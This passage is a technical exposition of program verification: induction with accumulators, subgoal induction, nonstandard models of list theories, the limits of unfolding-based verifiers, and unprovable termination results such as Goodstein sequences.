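It takes one step per item, and rev(u, Nil) should equal reverse(u). Induction on u fails at once with this statement. The hypothesis concerns rev(t, Nil), but rev(Cons(a, t), Nil) calls rev(t, [a]). This time the remedy is to prove more. We need a claim that describes what rev does with any accumulator:

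```
rev(u, v) = append(reverse(u), v)     for every list v
```

For u = Nil, both sides equal v. For the inductive step, let u = Cons(a, t). The left side, rev(Cons(a, t), v), is rev(t, Cons(a, v)), which equals append(reverse(t), Cons(a, v)) by the induction hypothesis. The right side, append(reverse(Cons(a, t)), v), is append(append(reverse(t), [a]), v). These are the same list because append is associative, which means that joining three lists gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is joined first. Setting v to Nil gives the original statement.

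The statement one proves by induction must include "for every list v", because the inductive step uses the hypothesis with Cons(a, v) in place of v. *Some simple examples of proofs* gives a rule of thumb. One can usually fix a program's other arguments before the induction begins if the program passes them unchanged to the recursive call. If it changes them, the induction hypothesis may have to cover all their values.

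Morris and Wegbreit (1975), in *Subgoal Induction*, give a more exact account of when a specification can be its own induction hypothesis. They replace the result of the recursive call with an arbitrary value z and assume only that z meets the specification. For the narrow statement about rev, the precondition is v = Nil and the required output is reverse(u). The recursive call has [a] as its accumulator, which violates the precondition, so the specification does not restrict z and the induction step fails. Morris and Wegbreit prove that this happens whenever the precondition holds for the original input but not for the recursive call, unless any result from that call would do.

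They also prove a positive result for programs with one recursive call. Suppose such a program halts on all allowed inputs and meets its specification, and its precondition carries over to the recursive call. The induction step is then valid if the specification is "tight", meaning that any two results it allows for the recursive call lead to the same final output. A specification that allows only one output for each input, like the wider claim about rev, is always tight.

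A valid induction step can still be hard to prove. The theorem about double reversal can serve as a specification for a single reversal, requiring the output z for an input u to satisfy reverse(z) = u. The induction step is then that reverse(z) = t implies reverse(append(z, [a])) = Cons(a, t). This implication holds for every z, but proving it requires the lemma, and therefore a second induction.

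### Comparing the leaves of two trees

Cartwright and McCarthy work through a longer example that uses all these techniques. The problem is to decide whether two trees have the same fringe, that is, the same leaves in the same order. One could compute fringe(x) and fringe(y) and compare the lists, but this builds both lists in full even if the first leaves already differ. Their program compares one pair of leaves at a time. It uses gopher, the program from the previous section that rearranges a tree until its leftmost leaf hangs directly from the top:

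```
samefringe(x, y) = x equal y, or x and y are both nodes
                                 and same(gopher(x), gopher(y))

same(Node(p, r), Node(q, s)) = p equal q and samefringe(r, s)
```

The trees Node(Node(A, B), C) and Node(A, Node(B, C)), where A, B and C are leaves, are not equal, so the program applies gopher to both. The first tree becomes Node(A, Node(B, C)) and the second stays as it is. The left leaves are now both A and the right branches are equal, so the program returns T.

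The proof needs three facts about gopher, which hold for every tree x that is not a single leaf:

- gopher(x) is a node whose left branch is a leaf.
- gopher(x) has the same fringe as x.
- gopher(x) has the same size as x, where size is the number of leaves.

All three follow by induction on the left branch of x. As with the accumulator, the induction hypothesis has to cover every right branch, because gopher moves pieces of the tree from left to right. The proof of the fact about fringes also uses the associativity of append, since gopher turns a tree with branches Node(p, q) and r into one with branches p and Node(q, r).

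The final theorem covers both termination and correctness. For all trees x and y, samefringe(x, y) has a value other than ⊥, and that value is T exactly when fringe(x) = fringe(y). The proof is by induction on size(x) + size(y). Cartwright and McCarthy state the formula for the induction and leave the details, which are short, to the reader.

If x and y are equal, the program returns T and the fringes are the same. If they differ and at least one is a leaf, it returns F. This is correct because two different leaves have different fringes, and the fringe of a node has at least two items. Otherwise, gopher turns the trees into Node(Leaf(a), r) and Node(Leaf(b), s). The fringes of x and y are then Cons(a, fringe(r)) and Cons(b, fringe(s)), which are equal exactly when a = b and fringe(r) = fringe(s). The program returns F if a and b differ, and otherwise calls samefringe(r, s). Since r and s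 each have one leaf fewer than the original trees, the measure falls by two, and by the induction hypothesis this call returns the correct result.

Cartwright and McCarthy also describe a version that is a single recursive program, which rotates one of the trees by one step at each call. As in gopher, only a left branch shrinks during a rotation, so the measure is an ordinal, ω times the total size plus the sizes of the two left branches.

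### Loops

Most programs are not written as recursive functions. They use loops that overwrite variables, and the usual way to reason about them is the Floyd–Hoare method, which attaches conditions to points in the program. A simple loop is easy to translate. "While p(x) is false, replace x with h(x)" computes this function:

```
f(x) = if p(x) then x else f(h(x))
```

In the method of inductive assertions, one looks for an invariant, a relation q(x, y) between the starting value x and the current value y that holds every time round the loop. Cartwright and McCarthy express the method as an axiom schema, which in slightly expanded form is:

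```
if   Pre(x) implies q(x, x),
and  q(x, y) and not p(y) together imply q(x, h(y)),
and  q(x, y) and p(y) together imply Post(x, y),       for all x and y,
then Pre(x) and f(x) ≠ ⊥ together imply Post(x, f(x))  for every x
```

The computer file of their memo has p(x) where it should have p(y), so the schema tests the starting value instead of the current one. This error lets the schema prove false results. One example is a loop that subtracts 1 from x until x is 0. If Pre(x) and q(x, y) are both "x > 0" and Post is false for all values, the faulty schema proves that the loop never ends when it starts from a positive number, which contradicts the program's own equation.

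Subgoal induction, the method that Morris and Wegbreit named, needs no invariant in many cases. It works backwards from the end of the loop:

```
if   p(x) implies Post(x, x),
and  not p(x) and Post(h(x), z) together imply Post(x, z),  for all x and z,
then f(x) ≠ ⊥ implies Post(x, f(x))                         for every x
```

Morris and Wegbreit illustrate this kind of proof with a loop that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive integers x and y. While x and y differ, the loop subtracts the smaller from the larger. From 12 and 18 it goes to 12 and 6, then to 6 and 6, and returns 6. The proof that the result divides both original numbers starts with the case x = y, where x divides both. If z divides both numbers after a subtraction, it also divides both numbers before it, because the old larger number is the sum of the two new ones. This proves partial correctness, and the loop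 also halts because x + y falls at each step.

To prove the same fact by inductive assertions, someone has to think of an invariant such as "every number that divides both current values divides both original values". Morris and Wegbreit show that any proof in either style can be translated into the other by a fixed recipe, so the two styles differ in convenience. *Specifying Loops With Contracts* (Alexandru, 2019) describes later rules by Hehner and by Tuerk that also prove a loop correct from a relation between its initial and final states.

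Subgoal induction also applies to recursive programs that are not loops. For the 91-function, the condition for x ≤ 100 is that Post(x + 11, w) and Post(w, z) together imply Post(x, z), where w and z are the results of the two recursive calls. Cartwright and McCarthy show that their minimization schema follows from subgoal induction. They also sketch a general method for writing the conditions for any program, but call this part "somewhat conjectural".

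Both schemas establish only partial correctness, and proving that a loop terminates can require as much induction as a proof about a recursive program. Bergstra and Klop (1981), in *A formalized proof system for total correctness of while programs*, show exactly how termination relates to partial correctness. If a loop is partially correct for the postcondition "false", it never halts from a state that its precondition allows, because no final state satisfies "false". A loop therefore always halts if one can show this only for preconditions that no state satisfies.

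Proving that the countdown to 0 never terminates requires an invariant that is false for 0 and that holds for x − 1 whenever it holds for a positive x. The negation of such an invariant holds for 0, and holds for a positive x whenever it holds for x − 1. By ordinary induction, the negation holds for every natural number, so the invariant is never true. Bergstra and Klop accordingly find that their termination condition for this loop is equivalent to the induction schema for the natural numbers.

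### What each style can express

A theory that treats programs as functions can be used to compare them. The equation "rev(u, Nil) = reverse(u)" states that two programs compute the same function, and the associativity of append is an equation in which one program appears four times. Whether Floyd–Hoare reasoning can express such facts depends on what its assertions may mention, although Cartwright and McCarthy claimed that it cannot. Morris and Wegbreit prove that a fast program for listing the leaves of a tree agrees with a slow one by using the slow program's function in the fast one's specification. This requires an assertion language that includes recursive functions, which the first-order theory supplies.

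Assertions inside a loop, however, can describe the middle of a run, which a function from inputs to outputs leaves out. For example, insertion sort on an array, a row of numbered storage cells, shifts items along to make room for the one it is inserting. During the shifting, one item appears twice and the item being inserted is missing, so the array is not a rearrangement of the input. Filliâtre, in *Insertion sort (arrays)*, therefore asserts that putting the missing item back at the current position would give a rearrangement of the input. He remarks that this makes insertion sort harder to verify than some more efficient sorting programs. The version for lists has no such intermediate state, because it never overwrites anything.

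Treating a program as a function also hides its costs. Cartwright and McCarthy wanted to prove a bound on the storage that samefringe uses, but could not state it in their theory, because storage depends on how a machine computes the function. They could express some costs by means of a second program. This one counts how often append uses Cons:

```
conses(Nil, v)        = 0
conses(Cons(a, t), v) = 1 + conses(t, v)
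```

List induction proves that conses(u, v) is the length of u. But the theory treats conses as just another function, so the theorem doesn't show that conses counts the operations append performs. That follows from how conses was derived from append.

### Inputs outside the precondition

A proof that assumes a precondition gives no information about inputs that violate it. The lemma that insert preserves order begins "if sorted(u)", so it is true for the list [3, 1] whatever insert does with that list.

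Sometimes the theory does not determine what the program returns. Waldinger's axioms give no value for the left part of an atom, and Cartwright and McCarthy's axioms describe the number before n only when n is not 0. Different models can assign different values in these cases. A proof that never uses such a value is valid in every model, but a program run on a real machine may stop with an error or return a meaningless result. Coq requires every function to return a value, so a function that looks up the item at a given position in a list must return one even when the list is too short. Software Foundations describes two solutions from Coq's library. The caller can supply a default value, or the function can return a special result that means "none".

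According to Morris and Wegbreit, specifications usually leave the output open for such inputs because they "can never occur in program operation". This claim about the rest of the system needs its own justification. Within isort, the induction provides it by proving that insert only receives sorted lists. But if the list comes from a user or another program, the proof does not ensure that it is sorted. The specification could cover every list if the program checked its input and reported an error when the list was unsorted, but checking the order before each insertion means reading through the whole list.

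The loop for greatest common divisors is totally correct for positive integers. Given 0 and 5, it keeps replacing 5 with 5 − 0 and never stops.

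## Unintended models and why they do not undermine a proof

The induction schema excludes the universe with the extra lists eₖ, but other models with extra lists remain. No set of first-order axioms that are true of ordinary lists can exclude them all. Cartwright and McCarthy show this with the compactness theorem, which states that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one.

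The theorem follows from the completeness of first-order logic. If a set of sentences has no model, then there is a proof of a contradiction from it. That proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences have no model either.

### A list longer than every finite list

Take all the axioms for lists, including every instance of the induction schema, together with the equations of any programs under discussion. Add a new name c and infinitely many sentences about it:

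```
Nil        is a tail of c
[A]        is a tail of c
[A, A]     is a tail of c
[A, A, A]  is a tail of c
and so on
```

In the universe of ordinary lists, the axioms are true, and any finite selection of these sentences is true if c is the longest list of A's mentioned in the selection. By compactness, there is a universe in which the axioms and all the sentences about c are true. There, c cannot be an ordinary list, because it has infinitely many tails, and an ordinary list with n items has only n + 1 (counting itself and Nil).

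Unlike e₀, the list c has an end, because induction proves that Nil is a tail of every list. It also has a reversal, which starts with A. But removing items from the front of c one at a time never reaches the end. If the theory includes numbers, the length of c is greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Each removal lowers this length by one, and the removals can continue for ever, so even the numbers in this universe contain an infinite descending chain.

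Every induction axiom is still true in this universe. For one to be false, some formula would have to be true of Nil, true of Cons(a, t) whenever it is true of t, and false of some list. Being an ordinary list is a property of this kind, so no formula can express it in this universe.

### A computation that never ends but provably halts

The following program removes items until none are left:

```
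end(Nil)        = Nil
end(Cons(a, t)) = end(t)
```

List induction immediately proves that end(u) = Nil for every list u. In a theory with ⊥, this proves that the program halts. A theorem is true in every model, so end(c) = Nil, yet computing end(c) by following the program step by step would never finish. Cartwright and McCarthy point out that taking tails of such an object never ends, although the axioms prove the sentence that normally expresses termination.

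This sentence expresses termination only in the standard model. The equation end(c) = Nil gives only the value of a function, not the steps that compute it. The tables described earlier, in which every entry follows from later ones, can represent those steps. The universe with c contains a table for end(c), but this table has an entry for every tail of c, so it is itself a list longer than every finite list. "There is a finished computation" is true in this universe because its finished computations may have more than any ordinary number of steps. In the standard model every table is an ordinary list, so the same sentence means that the program halts after finitely many steps.

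### Why every theorem holds for real data

Programmers want to know about the standard model, and a proof gives them that knowledge on two premises.

One premise is that the axioms are true of real, finite data. Different constructors do give different results, and a list does determine its head and tail. The induction schema is true because finitely many uses of Cons build any real list from Nil. The equation of a program is true if its name stands for the function that the program computes, with the value ⊥ wherever the program runs for ever. (Whether a machine's data fit the axioms is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

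The other premise is that the rules of proof preserve truth, which means that in any universe where the starting sentences are true, the derived sentence is also true. One such rule derives B from A and "if A then B", and another derives P([1, 2]) from "P(u) for every list u". Every line of a proof is therefore true in the standard model, including the last, so end(u) is Nil for every real list u. Since end stands for the function that the program computes, the program returns Nil for every such list.

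A theorem is true in every model of the axioms, including the standard one, so unintended models cannot make a false statement provable. They can only prevent a true statement from being proved, when it is false in one of them. By the completeness theorem, any statement without a proof is false in some model, so the true statements about lists that a theory cannot prove are exactly those that are false in one of its nonstandard models.

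Consistent axioms can still prove false theorems about real lists. Without induction, the axioms for lists and the equations for append are consistent with the sentence "append(u, Nil) ≠ u for some list u", because all of them are true in the universe with the lists eₖ. Adding this sentence to them as an axiom would never produce a contradiction, but the sentence would then be a theorem, and it is false for real lists.

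### Changing the logic

The second-order induction axiom, which covers every property of lists, excludes all the extra lists. Together with the axioms for Nil and Cons, it fixes the intended model completely. If two universes satisfy these axioms and have the same items, we can pair Nil in one with Nil in the other and, whenever t is paired with t′, pair Cons(a, t) with Cons(a, t′). By induction in each universe, every list has exactly one partner, so the universes differ only in the names of their lists.

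The sentences about c also show a limitation of second-order axioms. If we add these sentences to the second-order axioms, the resulting set has no model, because the axioms make every list ordinary, so a contradiction follows from the set. But any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences about c, and some ordinary list satisfies those. Therefore, no correct system of finite proofs can derive everything that follows from second-order axioms. A second-order theory describes the right universe, but, like a first-order theory, it leaves some truths about that universe without a proof.

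The logician Leon Henkin restored completeness by allowing models in which "for every property" ranges over only some of the properties. These models can again contain extra lists. In *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I*, Andréka, Németi and Sain applied Henkin's approach to running programs. Their models contain data, a collection of moments in time, and a function that gives the content of each program variable at each moment. The moments must satisfy chosen axioms, such as those of arithmetic, but need not be 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a run may continue past every ordinary moment.

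Andréka and colleagues gave a proof system for this wider notion of a run. It can derive everything that follows from a given theory, and a machine can check its proofs. They showed that the system is strictly stronger than the Floyd–Hoare method. In *Abstracts for publications in nonstandard dynamic logic*, Andréka and Németi report that the Floyd–Hoare method is complete for a class of nonstandard runs called continuous traces, but not for standard runs.

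In a 1984 paper, Cartwright interpreted recursive programs in nonstandard universes by taking the least defined of the solutions that a formula can define. With that interpretation, end(c) is Nil in the universe with c, as the theorem requires. The least defined of all solutions would give end a value only for ordinary lists, since only those computations finish. The formula "end(u) ≠ ⊥" would then be true of exactly the ordinary lists, and induction would fail.

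### The exact limit of unfolding

Nonstandard models can also explain why a verification tool fails. Liquid Haskell and Leon, which verify programs in the languages Haskell and Scala, repeatedly replace program calls with their definitions and pass the result to an automatic solver. In *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs*, which extends a paper of 2023, Adithya Murali, Lucas Peña, Ranjit Jhala and P. Madhusudan determine exactly what this technique can prove. Their version of it tests a statement about all x as follows:

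1. Assume that the statement is false for some x.
2. Ask the solver whether the current assumptions can all be true. The solver knows the theories of constructors and integers, but it treats a program as an arbitrary function that satisfies the assumptions.
3. If they cannot all be true, the statement is proved.
4. Otherwise, find every program call in the assumptions, add the program's equation for those particular arguments, and go back to step 2.

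The solver can always answer because its formulas contain no "for all" or "there exists". Suppose we want to prove that insert(i, Nil) is sorted. The solver first finds no contradiction in assuming that it is unsorted. The procedure then adds the equation insert(i, Nil) = Cons(i, Nil) and the definition of "sorted" for that list. A list with one item is sorted, so the solver now finds a contradiction.

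Murali and colleagues prove that the procedure succeeds exactly when the statement is true in every model of the combined theory, which consists of the theories of the constructors and the items, together with the equations of the programs. This theory has no induction axioms that mention programs, so its models include universes like the one with the lists eₖ.

If the procedure succeeds, the statement is true in all these models, since every step preserves truth. For the converse, suppose the procedure runs for ever. The assumptions at each stage have a model, so by compactness all of them together have a model. In this model the statement is false, and the program equations hold for all arguments that the procedure reached but may fail for others. Murali and colleagues correct the values at any finite number of these other arguments, one at a time, starting with those that depend on no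 other incorrect value. The corrections do not affect the arguments already reached, because calls from those arguments lead only to arguments that the procedure also reached. A second use of compactness then gives a model in which the equations hold everywhere and the statement is still false.

The corrections are possible only if no value depends on itself. The theorem therefore requires the definitions to be provably acyclic, which means that the combined theory must prove that some measure falls at each recursive call. Termination on ordinary data is not enough, as this pair of programs shows:

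```
std(x) = if x = Nil then true else std(tail(x))
odd(x) = if std(x) then true
         else if head(x) = 0 then odd(x)
         else not odd(x)
```

On ordinary lists std always returns true, so odd does too. odd(y) is also true for every y in every other model that satisfies both equations. If odd(y) were false, std(y) would be false, and so would std(Cons(1, y)). The last line would then make odd(Cons(1, y)) equal to its own negation. But the procedure never finds this argument, because it examines only y and its tails, not the longer list Cons(1, y).

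Liquid Haskell's strategy is also weaker than the procedure in the theorem. It unfolds a branch of a program only when it can show that the branch applies. For example, if a program returns 1 for positive numbers and 2 for all others, Liquid Haskell cannot prove that the result is always positive until the user splits the proof into two cases.

### Models that defeat unfolding

One of the paper's examples is a test R on lists of integers:

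```
R(Nil)                  is false
R(Cons(a, Nil))         if and only if  a = 1
R(Cons(a, Cons(b, t)))  if and only if  a = b and R(Cons(b, t))
```

For an ordinary list, R(x) means that x has at least one item and that all its items are 1. R(x) therefore implies head(x) = 1, but unfolding cannot prove this. If we assume that R(x) is true and head(x) is not 1, one unfolding excludes Nil and lists of one item, the next excludes lists of two items, and so on. After n rounds, x might still be a longer list that starts with n + 1 copies of 2.

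We can build a model in which the statement is false by adding to the ordinary lists an extra list (s, k) for every infinite sequence s of integers and every integer k. On extra lists, cons puts an item in front of s and adds 1 to k. Including k prevents cycles, since otherwise the sequence 2, 2, 2, … would be its own tail. We define R to be true of an extra list exactly when all its items are equal. This satisfies the third line of the definition, and the first two concern only ordinary lists. But R is true of the extra list with the sequence 2, 2, 2, … and k = 0, whose head is 2, because the test for 1 applies only to the last item and this list has no last item.

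Induction removes this model. Let P(u) be "if R(u), then head(u) = 1".

- P(Nil) is true because R(Nil) is false.
- Assume P(t) and R(Cons(a, t)). If t is Nil, then a = 1 by the second line of the definition. If t is Cons(b, s), the third line gives a = b and R(t). By P(t), b is 1, so a is 1 too.

As with the lists eₖ, the premises of the induction axiom are true in this model but the conclusion is false, so adding the axiom excludes the model. A Liquid Haskell user adds the axiom by writing the proof as a recursive function. The recursive call on the tail gives the solver P(t) as an assumption, and one unfolding of R then completes the proof.

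The same universe of extra lists defeats a more practical example, a program that looks for a number in a sorted list and stops early if it meets a larger one:

```
mem(k, Nil)        = false
mem(k, Cons(h, t)) = if k = h then true
                     else if k < h then false
                     else mem(k, t)
```

Let elems(x) be the set of items in x. The specification is that, for sorted x, mem(k, x) is true exactly when k is in elems(x). The recursive definition makes elems(Nil) empty and elems(Cons(h, t)) equal to elems(t) with h added. For each extra list, let elems contain the list's items and −1. The definition still holds, because −1 is in the sets for both the list and its tail. Let mem(k, x) be true of an extra list when k occurs in it with no larger item before it. (The paper uses a slightly different rule for mem, which breaks the program's equation on some unsorted lists.)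 The sequence 0, 0, 0, … is sorted and its set is {0, −1}, but the program does not find −1, because −1 is less than 0.

An induction hypothesis about the tail repairs this proof too. If k is less than the head of a sorted list, it is also less than the head of the tail, unless the tail is empty. The program therefore does not find k in the tail, so by the hypothesis k is not in the tail's set. Requiring instead that every list have a natural number as its length would not help, because the integers also have nonstandard models. An extra list could have a length from which repeatedly subtracting 1 never reaches 0, as c does.

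Sometimes even the induction hypothesis is too weak. The earlier proof that reverse(reverse(u)) = u needed a lemma about append. Murali and colleagues construct a model which shows that unfolding cannot replace the lemma, even if one assumes the theorem for every tail that the unfolding reaches. Each extra list in this model has an endless front, read from the start, and an endless back, read from the end. Reversing a list swaps the two, except that if the last item is 0, the result gets an additional 0 at the start:

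```
x                     front 0, 1, 2, …       back 1, 2, 3, …
reverse(x)            front 1, 2, 3, …       back 0, 1, 2, …
reverse(reverse(x))   front 0, 0, 1, 2, …    back 1, 2, 3, …
```

The equations for reverse hold, because adding an item to the front of a list leaves the list's last item unchanged and puts the new item at the end of the reversal. Any list made by removing one or more items from the front of x starts with a positive number, and reversing it twice gives it back, so the theorem is true for these lists but false for x. The missing lemma, reverse(append(v, [a])) = Cons(a, reverse(v)), is false in this model when a is 0, so adding it excludes the model.

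Users can keep adding lemmas and induction axioms, each of which excludes more models. But no list of true axioms that a computer can generate will make every true statement of this kind provable. Short recursive programs define addition and multiplication, so for every polynomial equation, the claim that it has no solution in the natural numbers is a statement of this kind. If such a list were enough, a computer could find all the equations without solutions by generating every proof. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this.

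## Halting programs that a theory cannot prove to halt

When a program halts on a particular input, a theory that contains its equation can prove that it halts, because the computation fits in a finite table that a proof can check entry by entry. A theory may be unable to prove that a program runs for ever on some input, because there is no finished table to check. It may also be unable to prove that a program halts on every input, because a finite proof cannot go through infinitely many tables. Similarly, the theory behind the Prolog prover LPTP can prove termination for each individual query that terminates, but not every true statement about infinitely many queries.

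### A search that never ends

Cartwright and McCarthy describe a program that never halts, although the axioms for its data cannot prove this. A proof is a finite string of symbols that a computer can check, so one can number all the proofs from the axioms for Lisp data and search them for a contradiction:

```
search(n) = if proof number n proves Nil ≠ Nil then n else search(n + 1)
```

The axioms are true of real lists, so they are consistent and search(0) never halts. But proving from the axioms that search(0) never halts would also prove that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for every consistent theory that can describe its own proofs and whose axioms a computer can list. The statement search(0) = ⊥ is therefore true but cannot be proved from the axioms. In some nonstandard models, search(0) has a value, the number of a "proof"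 longer than every finite string of symbols.

### Goodstein sequences

Peano arithmetic is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order, and its induction schema covers every formula about these. *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (Kirby and Paris, 1982) presents a program that halts on every input, though Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

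The program works on sequences that Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, then the exponents of the exponents, until nothing larger than 2 remains. To get the next number, replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way in base 3, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence from 266 begins:

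```
2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2       266
3^(3^(3+1)) + 3^(3+1) + 2       39 digits
4^(4^(4+1)) + 4^(4+1) + 1       617 digits
5^(5^(5+1)) + 5^(5+1)           10,922 digits
```

A recursive program can count the steps until such a sequence reaches 0:

```
good(b, m) = if m = 0 then 0 else 1 + good(b + 1, change(b, m) − 1)
```

Here change(b, m) is m with every b replaced by b + 1, computed by a recursive program. If m is 0, it returns 0. Otherwise, let bᵉ be the largest power of b that is at most m, and write m as bᵉ × k + r, with r less than bᵉ. The program returns (b + 1)^change(b, e) × k + change(b, r). Both e and r are less than m, so change halts.

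The sequence from 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. In base 2, 3 is 2 + 1. Replacing the 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3, this is the base itself, so replacing it with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. From then on the number is smaller than the base, so there is nothing to replace and each step only subtracts 1.

The Goodstein sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. In base 5, the number 60 is 2·5² + 2·5, with no units. The next step changes each 5 to a 6 and subtracts 1. Since there are no units, the 1 has to come out of one of the sixes, which leaves 2·6² + 6 + 5. The five new units run out at base 11, and the units that replace them run out at base 23. Each time the units run out, the base plus one is twice what it was the last time.

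At base 23 the number is 2·23², and the next step turns one of the two squares into 23·24 + 23. Reducing these terms to zero takes 24 doublings of the base, to 402,653,183. The next step breaks up the remaining square, and reducing the resulting terms to zero takes another 402,653,184 doublings. Kirby and Paris give the total number of steps as 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3, which has 121,210,695 digits. In the second half of these steps, the number decreases by one each time.

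### Why every sequence ends

The proof that all these sequences end replaces the base with the ordinal ω at every step:

```
base 2    4  = 2^2                  ω^ω
base 3    26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2       ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2
base 4    41 = 2·4² + 2·4 + 1       ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1
base 5    60 = 2·5² + 2·5           ω²·2 + ω·2
base 6    83 = 2·6² + 6 + 5         ω²·2 + ω + 5
```

The ordinals decrease even while the numbers increase. Changing the base has no effect on the ordinal, because every base becomes ω. Subtracting 1 lowers the ordinal, because two ordinals in this notation compare exactly as two numbers written in the same base do, starting with the highest power. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, calls this correspondence Goodstein's main insight. A sequence that never reached 0 would give an infinite descending chain of ordinals, which is impossible, so the ordinal is a measure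 for the program `good`.

The ordinals that can occur are those written with natural numbers, ω, addition, multiplication and powers. They include ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every taller tower, and the first ordinal beyond all of them is ε₀. Each has a finite notation, so Peano arithmetic can represent them and prove that the measure decreases at each call of `good`. But it cannot prove that every decreasing computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is finite.

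For any particular starting number, Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence ends. The statement about all starting numbers fails only in nonstandard models. Kirby and Paris construct such a model, in which the sequence starting from a certain tower of 2s never reaches 0. The tower's height is greater than every ordinary number.

### How induction limits the functions

There is a more general reason why the theory cannot prove that good halts. A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that, for every input x, there exists a finished computation with some result y. The theory's induction axioms determine which functions are provably total.

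The theory IΣ₁ has the usual axioms of arithmetic but allows induction only on existential statements, which have the form "there exists a z such that ..." followed by a condition that a finite check can settle. Its provably total functions are exactly the primitive recursive functions, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provably Computable Functions* credits to at least Mints, Parsons and Takeuti. *A Simple Proof of Parsons' Theorem* (Ferreira, 2005) derives it from Herbrand's theorem. Primitive recursive functions, such as addition, multiplication and powers, are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before each loop starts.

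One direction of the result is easy to understand. A proof by induction that a value exists for every n gives a value for 0 and a way to get from the value for n to the value for n + 1. A program can find the value for 100 by starting with the value for 0 and repeating the step 100 times, which is a loop of this kind.

Ackermann's function grows faster than every primitive recursive function, so IΣ₁ cannot prove that it always halts. The earlier proof used two nested inductions, and IΣ₁ does not allow the outer one because its hypothesis, that A(m − 1, n) has a value for every n, is not an existential statement. Peano arithmetic allows induction on statements with any number of alternations between "for every" and "there exists", so it can prove that Ackermann's function and many much faster-growing functions always halt.

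Georg Kreisel showed in 1952 which functions Peano arithmetic can prove total. They are those that one can compute by recursion on ordinals below some fixed ordinal less than ε₀, where each call makes at most one further call, with a lower ordinal. The Hardy functions are the standard examples:

```
H(0, n)     = n
H(α + 1, n) = H(α, n + 1)
H(α, n)     = H(α[n], n)       if α has no immediate predecessor
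```

Here α[n] is the n-th term of a fixed sequence that climbs towards α. For example, ω[n] is n, ω²[n] is ω·n, and (ω^ω)[n] is ωⁿ. With these choices H(ω, n) is 2n and H(ω², n) is n × 2ⁿ, while H(ω^ω, n) grows like Ackermann's function. (The measure given earlier for Ackermann's function stays below ω². It can be so low because that program makes one recursive call inside another, which Kreisel's form of recursion does not allow.)

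In *Unprovability results involving braids*, Carlucci, Dehornoy and Weiermann (2007) use the Hardy functions to put the theories on one scale. Kirby and Paris provide matching examples, with sequences that may start in any base n:

| Induction allowed on | Ordinals available | Sequences that the theory cannot prove to end |
|---|---|---|
| "there exists" (IΣ₁) | below ω^ω | those from numbers below n^n |
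| "there exists ... for every" (IΣ₂) | below ω^(ω^ω) | those from numbers below n^(n^n) |
| all formulas (Peano arithmetic) | below ε₀ | those from all numbers |

Every function that Peano arithmetic can prove total eventually stays below some Hardy function indexed by an ordinal less than ε₀. The number of steps in a Goodstein sequence, as a function of its starting value, outgrows all of these Hardy functions. Cichon (1983), in *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results*, used this comparison to prove Kirby and Paris's theorem. Caicedo (2007), in *Goodstein's function*, computed the number of steps in terms of a closely related family of functions.

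ACL2 lies above Peano arithmetic on this scale. It accepts any ordinal below ε₀ as the value of a measure, and its rule for definitions assumes that these ordinals have no infinite descending chain, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. To get `good` accepted, a user has to prove only that the measure falls at each call, and this proof could also be done in Peano arithmetic.

### From programs to data

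Cartwright and McCarthy show why a special logic of programs would not help prove what the first-order theory cannot. For any sentence S about a recursive program, they construct a sentence S′ that refers only to the data and the basic operations on them, and the theory proves that S and S′ are equivalent.

The construction uses the tables described earlier. Let Table(x, y) mean that there is a table with the entry f(x) = y at the top, in which every entry follows from later ones. For every y other than ⊥, the theory can prove that f(x) = y if and only if Table(x, y). The proof has two parts:

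- Suppose that there is such a table. The program's equation computes each entry from later entries, so induction from the end of the table shows that every entry is true of f. In particular, f(x) = y.
- For the converse, let φ(x) be the y for which Table(x, y) holds, or ⊥ if there is none. Put φ in place of f on the right side of the program. If the result is not ⊥, the calculation used only a few values of φ, at most one for each recursive call in the program's text. Joining the tables for these values and adding a new entry on top gives a table for x, so the result is φ(x). This is the premise of the minimization schema, which then gives f(x) ⊑ φ(x). So if f(x) has a value, there is a table for it.

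Replacing f with Table throughout S gives S′. The theorem applies only if the language of the data can describe tables. For programs with several arguments, the construction in the memo describes call-by-value, and call-by-name needs tables in which some arguments may be missing.

If the theory cannot prove S, it also cannot prove S′, a statement about lists or numbers that contains no program. Proving S therefore requires stronger assumptions about the data. Cartwright and McCarthy conclude that the impossibility of axiomatising total correctness is "just a matter of the Goedelian incompleteness of the data domain".

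### "Ordinary" programs

Cartwright and McCarthy expected all "ordinary" facts about programs to be provable, as all "ordinary" facts of elementary number theory are. This is a prediction rather than a theorem, because they did not define "ordinary".

The examples in their memo support it, since none needs an ordinal above ω², which is far below ε₀. Carlucci and colleagues remark that IΣ₁ already proves most of the usual mathematical results expressible in it. Cartwright and McCarthy also took an argument, which they called heuristic, from a book by the logician Paul Cohen. A theory of finite sets looks stronger than Peano arithmetic but is not, because numbers can encode the sets. Lists can represent finite sets easily, so Cartwright and McCarthy expected their axioms for Lisp to have about the same power and to allow convenient proofs.

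It is tempting to add that programs like good are too slow for anyone to use, so that any practical program must be provable. This does not follow, as a small change to the search program shows:

```
check(n) = if proof number n proves Nil ≠ Nil then check(n) else 0
```

Since the axioms are consistent, check examines one proof, returns 0 and halts for every n. It is fast and computes a constant function. But a proof that check always halts would again be a proof that the axioms are consistent, so the axioms cannot prove that it does. The programmer could add a generous limit on the number of steps. The new program would provably halt, but the axioms could not prove that it never reaches the limit.

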